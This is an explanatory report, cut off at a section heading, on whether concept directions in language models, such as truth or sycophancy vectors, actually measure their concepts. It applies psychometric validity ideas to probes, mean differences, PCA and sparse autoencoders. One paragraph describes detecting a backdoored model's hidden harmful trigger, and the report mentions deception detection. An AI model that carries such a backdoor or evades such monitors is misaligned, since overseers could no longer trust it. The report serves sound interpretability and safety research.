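# Convergent and discriminant validity of concept directions in language models

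## What a concept direction claims to measure, and why accuracy does not prove it

A concept direction is a vector inside a language model that researchers take to represent one concept, such as truth, honesty or sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). As the model processes text, it represents each piece as a long list of numbers. The direction is a pattern across those numbers, and researchers treat the strength of the pattern as a measure of how much of the concept is present. They use directions to look for deception in a model and to steer its behaviour. Both uses assume that the direction represents the concept it is named after.

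The usual evidence that a direction measures its concept is that its readings sort labelled examples correctly. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the readings could also sort the examples correctly by tracking something that tends to accompany the concept. Psychologists faced the same problem decades ago with tests of anxiety and intelligence. They came to ask also whether a test agrees with independent measurements of the same trait (convergent evidence) and whether it can be distinguished from measurements of other traits that tend to accompany its target (discriminant evidence). Both questions also apply to directions.

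### From a pair of sentences to a score

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Most work on directions uses the residual stream, a running sum that each layer reads from and adds to. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes the stream at any layer as the token's starting numbers plus every update so far. The list of numbers for one token at one layer is called an activation.

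True and false statements make the clearest example. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, used fixed templates to build lists of short factual sentences, such as "The city of Tokyo is in Japan" (true) and "The city of Chicago is in Canada" (false). They ran Meta's LLaMA-2 models on these sentences and, in the 13-billion-parameter version, recorded the layer 15 activation at the punctuation mark ending each sentence. They chose this location based on a swapping experiment. They took a prompt that ended in the false claim about Chicago, replaced its activations one at a time with those from the same prompt with "Toronto" in place of "Chicago", and checked whether the model's answer moved from FALSE towards TRUE. Replacing the activations at the end of the statement had a clear effect, which suggested that information about the whole sentence collects there.

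The direction then takes one subtraction. Average the activations of the true statements, average those of the false ones, and take the difference:

θ = μ(true) − μ(false)

This is the mean-difference direction. To score a new statement, we take the dot product of its activation with θ, multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results. If activations had only two numbers, an average of (3, 1) for true statements and (1, 2) for false ones would give the direction (2, −1). A new statement at (2.5, 1) would score 2 × 2.5 − 1 × 1 = 4, and one at (1, 2) would score 0. Other methods also produce directions, such as training a linear probe, a simple classifier that learns to predict the label from the activation.

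Researchers test a direction by scoring statements they did not use to find it. A common summary is the AUROC, the chance that a random true statement scores higher than a random false one. A value of 1 means a perfect ranking, 0.5 means chance, and anything below 0.5 means false statements tend to score higher than true ones. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), probes that ranked simple factual statements almost perfectly from layer 4 onward had an AUROC near 0 on the negated statements in layers 4 to 10. AUROC depends only on how true statements rank against false ones, so scores can shift without changing it as long as that ranking stays the same.

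A direction can also change what the model does. Steering adds a multiple of the direction to the activations while the model runs. Marks and Tegmark scaled their truth direction so that adding it to the activations for the average false statement raised the probe's output to its value for the average true one. They then had the model label claims about Spanish vocabulary TRUE or FALSE. On their scale, 0 means steering changed nothing and 1 means the model called false claims TRUE as confidently as it did true ones. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the mean-difference direction from the city sentences scored 0.77 on the Spanish claims, even though they were about a different topic.

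### What psychologists asked of a test

A committee of the American Psychological Association introduced the term construct validity in its work from 1950 to 1954 on what researchers should investigate before a psychological test is published. Cronbach and Meehl (1955) gave the idea its classic statement in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*. A construct is an attribute, such as anxiety proneness, that psychologists postulate in people and assume test performance reflects. Construct validity matters whenever no single outside criterion fully defines the attribute.

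Cronbach and Meehl give the example of a test X that correlates 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed a psychology exam. If X is used only to predict sweating, this correlation needs no interpretation. But if someone claims that X measures anxiety proneness, there are other possible explanations, such as that X measures academic aspiration. Cronbach and Meehl then add more invented findings. X correlates 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale and 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness, both of which fit anxiety. It barely correlates with social class or vocational aim, which makes aspiration an unlikely explanation.

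A truth direction is much like test X, and its accuracy on city sentences is one correlation with one criterion. Truth, unlike anxiety, comes with labels, and matching them would be enough if people only wanted to sort city sentences. But people want truth directions for statements that nobody has labelled, where interpreting the result depends on the concept of truth. Cronbach and Meehl made the same point about counsellors, who must forecast behaviour in situations for which nobody has worked out the test's correlation.

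Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, argued that a test must agree with independent ways of measuring the same trait and must not correlate too highly with tests of other things. They reasoned that defining a trait already means distinguishing it from others, and that those distinctions need checking. Marks and Tegmark, for example, define truth as the factual truth of a statement, as distinct from answering a question correctly, being sincere, or following instructions. They concede that their simple, uncontroversial sentences cannot separate truth from "commonly believed".

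Campbell and Fiske place reliability and validity on one continuum. Reliability is agreement between two attempts to measure the same trait by methods as similar as possible, and validity is agreement between attempts that use methods as different as possible. If two random halves of the city sentences give nearly the same truth direction, that is evidence of reliability. If city sentences and number comparisons, put through different procedures, give directions that score new statements similarly, that is convergent evidence, which counts for more.

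Campbell and Fiske insisted on different methods because any test score reflects both the trait and the way it was measured. In one of their examples, a 1934 study of schoolchildren, classmates' ratings of courtesy and honesty correlated at 0.74, while their ratings of honesty correlated at 0.12 with a word-association test of honesty. The ratings evidently reflected who was doing the rating more than any particular trait. For concept directions, the prompt template and the dataset correspond to the method, and directions for two concepts can look alike simply because they came from the same template. Campbell and Fiske's remedy was to measure several traits, each by several methods, and put all the correlations in one table.

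These ideas reached machine learning largely through work on fairness. Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, observed that computer scientists mostly judge a model by its predictions on unseen data, while social scientists also ask whether a measurement is consistent and whether it captures what it is meant to. One of their examples is a type of US healthcare model meant to identify the patients with the greatest needs by predicting who would cost the most. Black patients had cost less than other patients with the same needs because they had less access to care, so even a model that predicted cost perfectly would have underestimated their needs. Only 18% of the patients whom one such model picked for extra help were Black.

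Jacobs and Wallach treat validity as a matter of degree and warn that agreement with a measure that nobody has properly validated can give false security. Scores for the risk of reoffending will agree with one another if they all count arrests, including false ones, as crimes. Similarly, two truth directions from datasets in which the true sentences are also the likely-sounding ones would agree even if both tracked how likely a sentence sounds rather than whether it is true.

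Other researchers have since applied the same vocabulary to language models as judges of text, in *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), and to benchmark scores, in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026). In *The Proxy Presumption*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) criticise a practice similar to naming directions, in which researchers take a convenient geometric quantity, such as the similarity of two text vectors, and call it "novelty" or "creativity" without checking what else affects it.

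### Two scores with the same accuracy

Klein (2026), in *Decodability Is Not Validity*, gives a short proof that accuracy cannot detect this kind of mixing. T is the target, here 1 for a true statement and 0 for a false one. N is a neighbour concept, which is distinct from the target but may be correlated with it. Here N can be likelihood, with 1 for a sentence the model expects and 0 for one it does not. Truth and likelihood can differ in negated sentences. After "The city of Paris is not in", the largest LLaMA-2 model still rates "France" the most probable country, though that makes the sentence false. The proof compares a pure score, s1 = T, with a mixed one, s2 = T + 0.5N.

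| Statement | T (true) | N (likely) | s1 | s2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The city of Paris is in Japan | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The city of Paris is not in France | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| The city of Paris is not in Japan | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| The city of Paris is in France | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.5 |

Under s2, the lowest true statement scores 1 and the highest false one scores 0.5, so s2 has an AUROC of 1, like s1. But between the last two rows, where only likelihood changes, s2 rises by 0.5 while s1 stays the same. Any weight on N between 0 and 1 also gives an AUROC of 1 and a score that changes with likelihood.

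The difference does no harm for sorting statements with a threshold at 0.75, but it matters when someone reads the score as an amount. Suppose a developer tracks the average truth score of a model's answers, and further training makes the answers more predictable but no more accurate. If the answers go from all unlikely to all likely, the average of s2 rises by half the score difference between a false statement and a true one.

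The table gives each combination of truth and likelihood equal weight. In practice the two are usually correlated, and the AUROC then hides even more of the score's dependence on likelihood. Suppose 90% of true statements are likely and 90% of false ones are unlikely, and raise the weight on N to 1.5, so that the score depends more on likelihood than on truth. The score now misranks a pair only when it compares a true but unlikely statement (score 1) with a false but likely one (score 1.5). Such pairs make up 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%, of all true-false pairs, so the AUROC is still 0.99. Likelihood alone would get 0.90, because it ranks 81% of pairs correctly and ties on 18%, which count half. When the two labels coincide on every example, which is called aliasing, N alone gets a perfect 1.

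Marks and Tegmark's own data come close to this. Truth correlates with the log probability that the largest LLaMA-2 model assigns to the text, at 0.85 in the city sentences and −0.63 in the negated city sentences. Held-out sentences from the same list have the same correlation, so testing on them does not separate truth from probability. Klein also found the problem in trained models, where extractors with statistically equivalent AUROC differed up to several-fold in their sensitivity to the neighbouring concept.

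### Decoding, measuring and using a concept

People attach three different claims to a direction, often without saying which they mean.

The most modest claim is that a simple classifier can decode the concept from the activations. High accuracy on unseen examples supports this claim if the wording of the examples does not give the answer away. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) found that a classifier that saw only the words did little better than chance on most truth datasets. After training on plain and negated city sentences, it scored 0.50 on negated translation claims, while directions from the activations of two LLaMA-2 models scored 0.96 and 0.99 on the same test. These results are good support for the decoding claim in the case of truth.

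A stronger claim is that the score measures the concept, meaning that it varies with truth and does not also follow something else. This claim can fail for number comparisons. In the 13-billion-parameter model, a direction separates true from false sentences of the form "x is larger than y", but it classified only 7% of "x is smaller than y" sentences correctly. The wording-only classifier got none of them right. A direction that tracked whether the first number is larger would do about as badly, because the first number is larger in the true sentences of the first list and in the false sentences of the second.

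The third claim is that the model uses the direction to produce its output. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) point out that a probe can succeed on activations that have no causal link to the output, and they recommend using probes only as a source of hypotheses. Testing whether the model uses the direction requires an intervention, such as erasing the decoded information or steering with the direction, to see whether behaviour changes. Erasure experiments described in *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) found that a probe's performance need not correlate with how much a task depends on the information. In Marks and Tegmark's steering experiments, a logistic-regression probe trained on city sentences had an effect of 0.13, against 0.77 for their mean-difference direction, although the two classified translation claims about equally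 well.

Successful steering does not prove that a direction measures the concept either. Marks and Tegmark also computed a mean-difference direction from nonfactual text that ended in either a likely or an unlikely token. Probes trained on that text classified truth worse than chance on some datasets where truth and likelihood conflict, but the direction scored 0.70 in the same steering test, almost as high as the direction from the city sentences. They suspect this is because the test used translation claims, in which truth and probability correlate at 0.95. Barez and colleagues note that steering along one vector may alter several features at once.

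Some applications don't need a valid measurement. Barez and colleagues describe a detector for a model with a backdoor, a hidden trigger that switches on harmful behaviour. Its direction came from contrasting "yes" and "no" answers to questions such as whether the model was doing something dangerous, and it detected the triggered cases with an AUROC above 99%. That may be enough for someone who wants an alarm for that one model. But calling a direction a "truth direction" or "honesty direction" implies that its score measures the concept in other texts as well. The rest of this report is about that claim, and covers decoding and causal use only where they bear on it.

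## Four ways to extract a direction, and why they can differ

Agreement between methods can count as convergent evidence only if we know what a disagreement would mean. Methods optimise different quantities, so two methods can produce different vectors from the same activations and labels, each right for its purpose. Most work on language models uses one of four methods: the mean difference, the linear probe, the first principal component, or a latent from a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network trained to reconstruct activations from a few active units.

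### Class means and linear probes

As in the truth example, the mean difference is the average of the positive examples (those with the concept) minus that of the negative ones:

Δ = μ₊ − μ₋

Among vectors of the same length, the one along Δ gives the largest gap between the average positive and average negative scores. This direction does not account for how widely the scores spread around those averages, and a large gap separates the classes poorly if the spread is even larger.

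A linear probe takes the spread into account. Logistic regression, the usual choice, gives each activation h a probability of having the concept,

p(h) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

and adjusts the vector w and the number b to make the true labels as probable as possible, usually with a penalty that keeps w short. The trained w is the direction. No formula gives it directly, but the Fisher discriminant, a close relative, has one:

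w_F = Σ_W⁻¹ Δ

Σ_W is the within-class covariance matrix, which describes how much each dimension varies around its class average and how the dimensions vary together. Multiplying Δ by the inverse of Σ_W shrinks it along directions where examples of the same class vary widely and stretches it where they vary little. The resulting direction maximises the variance of the score between classes relative to its variance within them. If both classes follow Gaussian (bell-shaped) distributions with the same covariance, no other score has a higher AUROC, and logistic regression with enough data gives the same direction, as Sadeghi and Becker (2026) point out in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*.

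A two-dimensional example shows that the mean difference and the Fisher direction can differ substantially. Suppose two Gaussian classes of equal size have mean difference Δ = (1, 1). Within each class, the dimensions are independent, with variance 4 in dimension 1 and 0.25 in dimension 2. The inverse covariance multiplies dimension 1 by 0.25 and dimension 2 by 4, so the Fisher direction is (0.25, 4). Its cosine with the mean difference, the dot product divided by both lengths, is 4.25 / (1.41 × 4.01) = 0.75, an angle of about 41 degrees.

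The difference in score between a random positive and a random negative averages w·Δ and has variance 2wᵀΣ_W w, so

AUROC = Φ( w·Δ / √(2wᵀΣ_W w) )

where Φ(x) is the chance that a standard Gaussian variable falls below x. The mean difference gives 2/√8.5 = 0.69 and an AUROC of 0.75. The Fisher direction gives 4.25/√8.5 = 1.46 and an AUROC of 0.93. The mean difference does worse because it gives dimension 1, which is mostly noise, the same weight as dimension 2.

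Real activations have thousands of dimensions, and researchers often have fewer examples than that, in which case Σ_W has no inverse. Sadeghi and Becker therefore use

w_λ = (Σ_W + λI)⁻¹ Δ

where I is the identity matrix. A very large λ swamps the covariance and leaves the mean difference, and a smaller λ moves the vector towards the Fisher end. In the example, λ = 1 gives (0.2, 0.8), with an AUROC of 0.89. The setting depends heavily on the scale of the activations. Sadeghi and Becker found an average within-class variance per dimension of about 0.01 in a Llama model and of several thousand in a Gemma model, so λ = 1 gives almost exactly the mean difference in the Llama model and adjusts strongly for covariance in the Gemma one. Trained probes have a similar complication. With fewer examples than dimensions and a weak penalty, logistic regression tends towards the direction that leaves the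 widest gap between the nearest examples of the two classes, which need not be the Fisher direction.

### The first principal component

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction along which a set of vectors varies most. *Representation Engineering* (2023) applies it to differences between paired activations. For a concept such as honesty, it runs the same text with an instruction that calls for honesty and with one that does not, then subtracts one activation from the other to get a difference dᵢ for each pair. The direction is the unit vector v that maximises the average of (v·dᵢ)².

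Squaring removes the sign, so v and −v fit equally well, and the computation may return a vector that points towards dishonesty instead of honesty. An AUROC of 0.9 then becomes 0.1. The usual fix requires labels. For example, the steering framework *EasySteer* (2025) flips v if the positive examples have a lower average projection on it than the negative ones.

Centring can distort the direction more. Standard PCA first subtracts the average of the pair differences, which is the mean difference itself. For example, if two pairs have differences (1.1, 0.9) and (0.9, 1.1), their average is (1, 1). Subtracting it leaves (0.1, −0.1) and (−0.1, 0.1), whose first principal component lies along (1, −1), at right angles to the mean difference.

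Reversing half of the differences prevents this. Reversing one pair in the example gives the vectors (1.1, 0.9) and (−0.9, −1.1). Their average is (0.1, −0.1), and centring leaves (1, 1) and (−1, −1), so the first component now points exactly along the mean difference. *Representation Engineering* reverses every other difference, and *Controlling Thinking Speed in Reasoning Models* (2025) reverses half of its 4,000 pairs. *EasySteer* has an option that subtracts each pair's midpoint from both members, which is equivalent to including every difference in both orders. Another option runs PCA on the raw differences, and its result depends on whether the PCA routine centres its input.

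Even without centring, the quality of the pairs matters. If the members of each pair differ only in the concept, all the differences lie close to Δ and so does the first component. If they differ in other ways, the largest variation may have nothing to do with the concept. In the two-dimensional example, pairing positives with negatives at random gives a component that lies almost entirely along the noisy dimension:

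| Direction | Vector | Cosine with mean difference | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | (1, 1) | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Regularised Fisher, λ = 1 | (0.2, 0.8) | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| Fisher | (0.25, 4) | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| First component, half the pairs reversed | (1, 0.13) | 0.79 | 0.66 |
| First component, centred without reversal | (1, 0) | 0.71 | 0.64 |

The reversed-pair component is closer to the mean difference by plain cosine than the Fisher direction is, but it ranks examples far worse. Plain cosine weights every dimension equally, which is one reason to consider other similarity measures.

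Ribeiro, Abdulsattar and colleagues (2026), in *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness*, describe a trade-off between PCA and the mean difference. PCA keeps only the dominant axis, so it loses the concept if something like length or formatting varies more than the concept does. The mean difference keeps everything that differs systematically between the classes, so it mixes the concept with whatever accompanies it. *Representation Engineering* reports that, with only a handful of examples, a small fraction of PCA runs did much worse than average because the first component had captured a superficial feature of the sample.

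### Filters and patterns

*On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) gives a general explanation for the gap between the probe and the mean difference, worked out for brain recordings. Suppose one sensor records a brain signal plus a strong heartbeat, and another records only the heartbeat. Subtracting the second reading from the first recovers the signal exactly, so the best weights are (1, −1). The second sensor has a large weight although it carries none of the signal, so when the signal changes, only the first reading changes and the recordings move along (1, 0).

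Haufe and colleagues call (1, −1) the filter and (1, 0) the pattern. A filter is a set of weights that reads a quantity out of the data, partly by cancelling noise. A pattern describes how the data change when the quantity changes. Any linear filter w has a corresponding pattern:

a ∝ Σ_h w

where Σ_h is the covariance of all the activations, both classes together. Each entry of a is proportional to the covariance between one dimension and the score.

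For the Fisher direction, the pattern is the mean difference. With equal class sizes, the overall covariance is the within-class covariance plus a contribution from the distance between the classes, Σ_h = Σ_W + ¼ΔΔᵀ. Multiplying by w_F = Σ_W⁻¹Δ gives

Σ_h w_F = Δ + ¼Δ(Δ·w_F) = (1 + ¼Δ·w_F) Δ

which is Δ times a number. In the two-dimensional example, Σ_h has rows (4.25, 0.25) and (0.25, 0.5), and multiplying it by (0.25, 4) gives (2.0625, 2.0625), which points along (1, 1). So the two vectors, 41 degrees apart, describe the same difference between the classes in two ways. The identity is exact for the Fisher discriminant. For a regularised or logistic probe it holds only approximately.

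Scoring a concept requires a filter, but steering adds a vector to the activation, so a pattern is the natural choice for steering. Marks and Tegmark's results fit this account, since their mean difference steered far better than their logistic probe. Sadeghi and Becker tested the account on directions ranging from the Fisher direction to the mean difference, holding the side effect on unrelated text fixed. In 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, the best direction for steering was closer to the mean difference than the best direction for probing. For sentiment, an intermediate direction had a 27–56% stronger steering effect than the mean difference itself, though this gain shrank or disappeared when the probe and the steering prompt used the same texts.

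*Navigating Neural Space* (Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) compared the mean difference with classifier weights in image classifiers. The researchers created pairs of images with and without a concept, such as a timestamp printed on a skin photograph, and took the change in activations as the true direction. In every convolutional layer of the network they tested, on three datasets, the mean difference was closer to the true direction, although the classifier weights separated the images better.

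Filters also vary more from one sample to the next, because they depend on the noise as well as the signal. Haufe and colleagues often got considerably different filters from recordings of the same person in the same session, while the patterns stayed fairly stable. So truth probes trained on two halves of a dataset may have a low cosine similarity even if the corresponding patterns are similar.

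Filters have an advantage with neighbour concepts, though, because they can cancel a neighbour as well as noise. In the earlier case, 90% of true statements are likely and 90% of false ones are unlikely. Suppose truth moves the activation one unit along one axis, likelihood moves it one unit along a perpendicular axis, and every dimension has some extra noise. The mean difference is then 1 along the truth axis and 0.8 along the likelihood axis, so its score rises 0.8 times as much with likelihood as with truth. For the Fisher score, with a noise variance of 0.01, that ratio is only 0.08. The Fisher formula can give likelihood less weight because likelihood also varies among statements with the same truth value.

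This protection is easily lost. With a noise variance of 1, the Fisher score's figure rises back to 0.73. If likelihood matches truth on every example, it does not vary within a class, and both methods weight likelihood and truth equally. Such differences may help explain Klein's finding that extractors with equivalent AUROC can differ several-fold in their sensitivity to a neighbour.

### A latent from a sparse autoencoder

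An SAE learns its directions without concept labels. For each latent i, it computes an activity from the activation h and then rebuilds h from the active latents:

fᵢ = max(0, eᵢ·h + cᵢ)

ĥ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

Training minimises the squared distance between h and ĥ while keeping most of the fᵢ at zero, either by penalising total activity or by capping the number of active latents. Each latent has an encoder vector eᵢ, which is used to compute fᵢ from h, and a decoder vector dᵢ, which is multiplied by fᵢ and added to ĥ.

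The encoder vector works as a filter and the decoder vector as a pattern. Suppose an SAE has two latents with decoder vectors (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8). An activation that contains only the second latent, at strength 1, is (0.6, 0.8). Its dot product with the first decoder vector is 0.6, even though the first latent is absent. An encoder vector of (1, −0.75) avoids this error because its dot product is 1 with the first decoder vector and 0 with the second. The activity fᵢ or the encoder vector is therefore better for detecting a concept, and the decoder vector is better for steering. When a paper reports the cosine between "the SAE direction" and a mean difference, the decoder vector is the appropriate SAE vector, because a mean difference is also a pattern.

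The SAE's latents have no concept labels, so someone has to decide which latent represents a concept such as honesty. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, rank latents by the absolute difference between their average activity on positive and on negative examples. They caution that this rule favours latents with large values. A latent that averages 10 on positives and 8 on negatives ranks above one that averages 1 and 0, even if the first fluctuates so much that it barely separates the classes and the second separates them perfectly. Dividing the difference by the latent's typical activity helps. Tyagi and Heimersheim skip this step because they train a probe on 1,024 latents, and earlier work had found that it matters mainly when fewer than 32 are kept, as when a single latent is chosen to represent a concept.

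The choice of latent also needs checking on new examples. One of the SAEs that Tyagi and Heimersheim used has 16,384 latents, so some will match a small set of labels by chance. An SAE may also split honesty across several latents or have none for it, since its training objective rewards accurate reconstruction with few active latents and doesn't require one latent per human concept.

### When the four should agree

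All four methods should give the same direction under fairly strict conditions. The classes must differ by a shift Δ along one axis, and Δ must be an eigenvector of the within-class covariance Σ_W, as it is when the spread within each class is the same in every direction. The probe then agrees with the mean difference. PCA also agrees if the shift dominates the paired differences, centring has not removed it, and labels have fixed the sign. The SAE agrees if it has one latent for the concept and that latent's decoder vector points along the shift. The encoder vector agrees only if that latent does not have to cancel the effects of other latents.

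Real data meet these conditions to varying degrees. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), for instance, reports average cosines between logistic and mean-difference directions from 0.80 to 0.99, with the lowest where the classes overlapped most.

A low cosine between a probe and a mean difference from the same data is weak evidence against either. Multiplying the probe by the activation covariance converts it to a pattern, like the mean difference. If a large gap remains, it needs another explanation, such as regularisation or too few examples. A low cosine between two mean differences from different datasets is more informative, because only the data differ.

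Agreement between methods on the same data is also weaker evidence than it looks. The Fisher direction is computed from the mean difference, and both use the same labels and texts. If every true sentence in those texts is also likely, both directions will track likelihood, and so may a principal component or an SAE latent chosen with those labels. By Campbell and Fiske's standard, four extraction methods run on one dataset with one prompt are still rather similar.

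## Choosing a measure of similarity and a baseline

Researchers usually report the agreement between two directions as a cosine. To judge whether a cosine of 0.3, for example, is high, readers need to know the cosine expected by chance, how well each direction agrees with itself when re-estimated, and whether the dimensions in which the vectors differ affect the scores.

### What a plain cosine leaves out

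A cosine of 1 means that two vectors point the same way, 0 that they are at right angles, and −1 that they point in opposite directions. Its square is the share of one vector's squared length that lies along the other, so at a cosine of 0.5 that share is only a quarter. Because the cosine weights every dimension equally, differences affect it even in dimensions where the activations barely vary or that later layers ignore.

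Vectors with a low cosine can have similar effects on a model's output. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, compared mean differences with first principal components for five traits, including formality and truthfulness, in two models. The cosines ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, yet text classifiers gave the two kinds of steered output similar ratings, at most about a quarter of a standard deviation apart. They explain this by arguing that many directions have no effect on the output, so adding one to a steering vector changes its cosine but not its effect. That doesn't explain the pair at −0.54, where the component the vectors share points in opposite directions. The ratings would also be similar if neither vector changed the text much.

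### Four baselines and a ceiling

Two random vectors in d dimensions have an average cosine of 0, with a standard deviation of 1/√d. *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (2026) gives the exact distribution, which is very close to a Gaussian when d is large. Ignoring the sign, the average cosine is about

√(2/(πd))

or 0.012 for d = 4096. *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (2026) counts a cosine as above this baseline if it exceeds 2/√d. With 4,096 dimensions that threshold is 0.031, which two vectors can pass with only 0.1% of their squared length in common.

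The random baseline is too easy because activations don't fill the space evenly. Even the difference between the averages of two random groups of texts tends to lie along the few axes where activations vary most. If λ₁, λ₂ and so on are the variances along the principal axes, the effective dimension is

d_eff = (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

and the typical chance cosine is about 1/√d_eff, a result that *Trainability Beyond Linearity in Variational Quantum Objectives* (2026) derives for a problem in quantum computing. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, put the effective dimension of their activations below 100, in a model with 8,192 dimensions. At 100, the typical chance cosine is 0.1, about nine times the figure for random vectors.

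A stricter baseline keeps the data but shuffles the labels. In *SteerCheck*, Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) took 128 pairs of activations that contrast sycophantic with non-sycophantic answers in Qwen3-14B. They randomly chose whether to reverse each pair's difference, then averaged the differences to get a new direction, repeating this 320 times. They also drew random directions from the whole activation space and from the span of the activations' first eight principal components.

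| Baseline direction | Standard deviation of its cosine with the real direction | Share with a cosine of 0.5 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.014 | 0% |
| Random within eight principal components | 0.34 | 8% |
| Shuffled labels | 0.58 | 25% |

The shuffled directions stay close to the real one because the pair differences resemble one another. If every difference were the same vector u, random reversals would leave some multiple of u, and the cosine would always be 1 or −1. In general, if u is the unit vector along the real direction and dᵢ is the difference for pair i, the standard deviation is roughly

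A = rms(dᵢ·u) / rms(‖dᵢ‖)

where rms is the root mean square over pairs. A was 0.61 here, close to the measured 0.58. The number of pairs cancels out of the formula, so collecting more of them does not make the baseline easier to beat. In 21 combinations of dataset, model and layer, the standard deviation never fell below 0.44.

To use this baseline for convergent evidence, we can shuffle the labels of dataset B and compare the resulting directions with the real direction from dataset A. If the real B direction agrees with A far better than the shuffled ones do, the agreement depends on the labels. If it doesn't, the result is ambiguous, because the axis that dominates the pairs could be the concept itself or something like answer length. Part of the problem is that the cosine ignores the length of the vectors. When the differences between pairs are consistent, randomly reversing them makes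 them mostly cancel, so their average is much shorter. We can keep this information by comparing dot products with A before rescaling the B directions.

The same experiment gives some support for using the plain cosine to predict steering effects. Luo and colleagues adjusted the strength of each direction so that all of them had the same side effect on unrelated text. Among the shuffled directions, the steering effect then had a rank correlation of 0.94 with the cosine to the real direction. Only four of the 320 had a larger effect than the real direction, and their cosines with it were between 0.80 and 0.93.

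Directions for unrelated concepts are another useful baseline if they come from the same template, layer and extraction method. Suppose the honesty directions from two datasets that share a template have a cosine of 0.4. If directions for honesty and verb tense also reach 0.4 under that template, the template probably accounts for the agreement, as the shared raters did in Campbell and Fiske's example of courtesy and honesty. Several unrelated concepts are better than one, since any single concept may be unexpectedly related to honesty.

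The upper limit is the cosine between directions extracted from two random halves of the data. *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* found split-half cosines of at least 0.91 for most of its directions, but 0.45 to 0.84 for the emotion and spatial directions for images in two of its three models. A cosine of 0.4 with another direction would be weak agreement in the first case but could be close to the upper limit in the second. This limit is slightly too low, because each half is noisier than the full dataset. Some researchers divide the observed agreement by such a limit, as *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) does for correlations between scores.

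### Weighting dimensions by how much the activations vary

Two probes can have a low cosine even when they score every text almost identically. A probe's weights hardly affect its scores in dimensions where the activations barely vary, so those weights can differ widely from one probe to another. The covariance-weighted cosine, or Mahalanobis cosine similarity, discounts such dimensions:

cos_Σ(w_A, w_B) = w_Aᵀ Σ w_B / ( √(w_Aᵀ Σ w_A) · √(w_Bᵀ Σ w_B) )

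Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations on a chosen dataset. If the two scores for an activation h are w_A·h and w_B·h, their covariance over the dataset is w_Aᵀ Σ w_B, and their variances are the two terms under the square roots. The formula divides the covariance by the two standard deviations, so it gives the correlation between the two scores on that dataset. It equals the plain cosine when activations vary equally and independently in every dimension.

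Take w_A = (1, 5) and w_B = (1, −5), and suppose the two dimensions are independent, with variances 100 and 0.01. The plain cosine is

(1 − 25) / 26 = −0.92

which suggests nearly opposite directions. The weighted cosine is

(100 − 0.25) / (100 + 0.25) = 0.995

because both scores depend almost entirely on the first dimension. An activation of (12, 0.1) scores 12.5 on A and 11.5 on B, and one of (−8, −0.1) scores −8.5 and −7.5. Reversing w_B gives the opposite mismatch, with a plain cosine of 0.92 and a weighted one of −0.995.

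The weighted cosine needs a baseline too. The effective dimension in this example is barely above 1, so almost any two directions have a weighted cosine near 1 or −1. For real activations, the weighted cosine of two random directions is typically about 1/√d_eff, which is 0.1 when the effective dimension d_eff is 100.

Ying and colleagues tested the measure on ten datasets about truth and lying in Llama-3.3-70B. They trained a logistic probe on each dataset and used it to rank the examples in every other one. They then measured how well the similarity between the two datasets' probes predicted the AUROC of this transfer, with Σ taken from the test data. The weighted cosine gave an R² of 0.98, so a straight line accounted for 98% of the variation in AUROC. The plain cosine gave an R² of 0.56. The plain cosine itself was near zero for most pairs, whether the probe transferred well (AUROC of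 0.99 from definitions to empirical facts) or badly (0.60 from sycophantic lies to definitions).

They also ran simulations with 500 to 1,000 dimensions, most of which had little variance. They drew activations from five distributions, including heavy-tailed and skewed ones, and trained probes at various angles to one another. R² ranged from 0.957 to 0.999 for the weighted cosine and from 0.012 to 0.553 for the plain cosine.

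This near-perfect fit has a mathematical explanation, which Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*, worked out. Let s be the gap between the average scores of the two classes on the test data, divided by the standard deviation of the scores within a class. For Gaussian scores, the earlier AUROC formula becomes Φ(s/√2). If the classes are also equal in size and the test data's own best direction separates them very well, the weighted cosine with that direction is close to s/√(4 + s²). Both quantities rise with s and flatten out at about the same rate, so plotting one against the other gives almost a straight line:

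| s | Weighted cosine | AUROC | 0.5 + 0.564 × weighted cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 0.83 | 0.98 | 0.97 |

Predicting transfer with this measure requires labels from the test data for the second probe, and anyone with those labels could measure the AUROC directly. The measure is still useful because it shows why transfer succeeds or fails. The relationship also held in two smaller models, at four layers of the large one, and on 24 datasets that included gender classification and general language benchmarks. R² was at least 0.93 in every condition, while for the plain cosine it fell as low as 0.06.

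### What depends on the data behind the covariance

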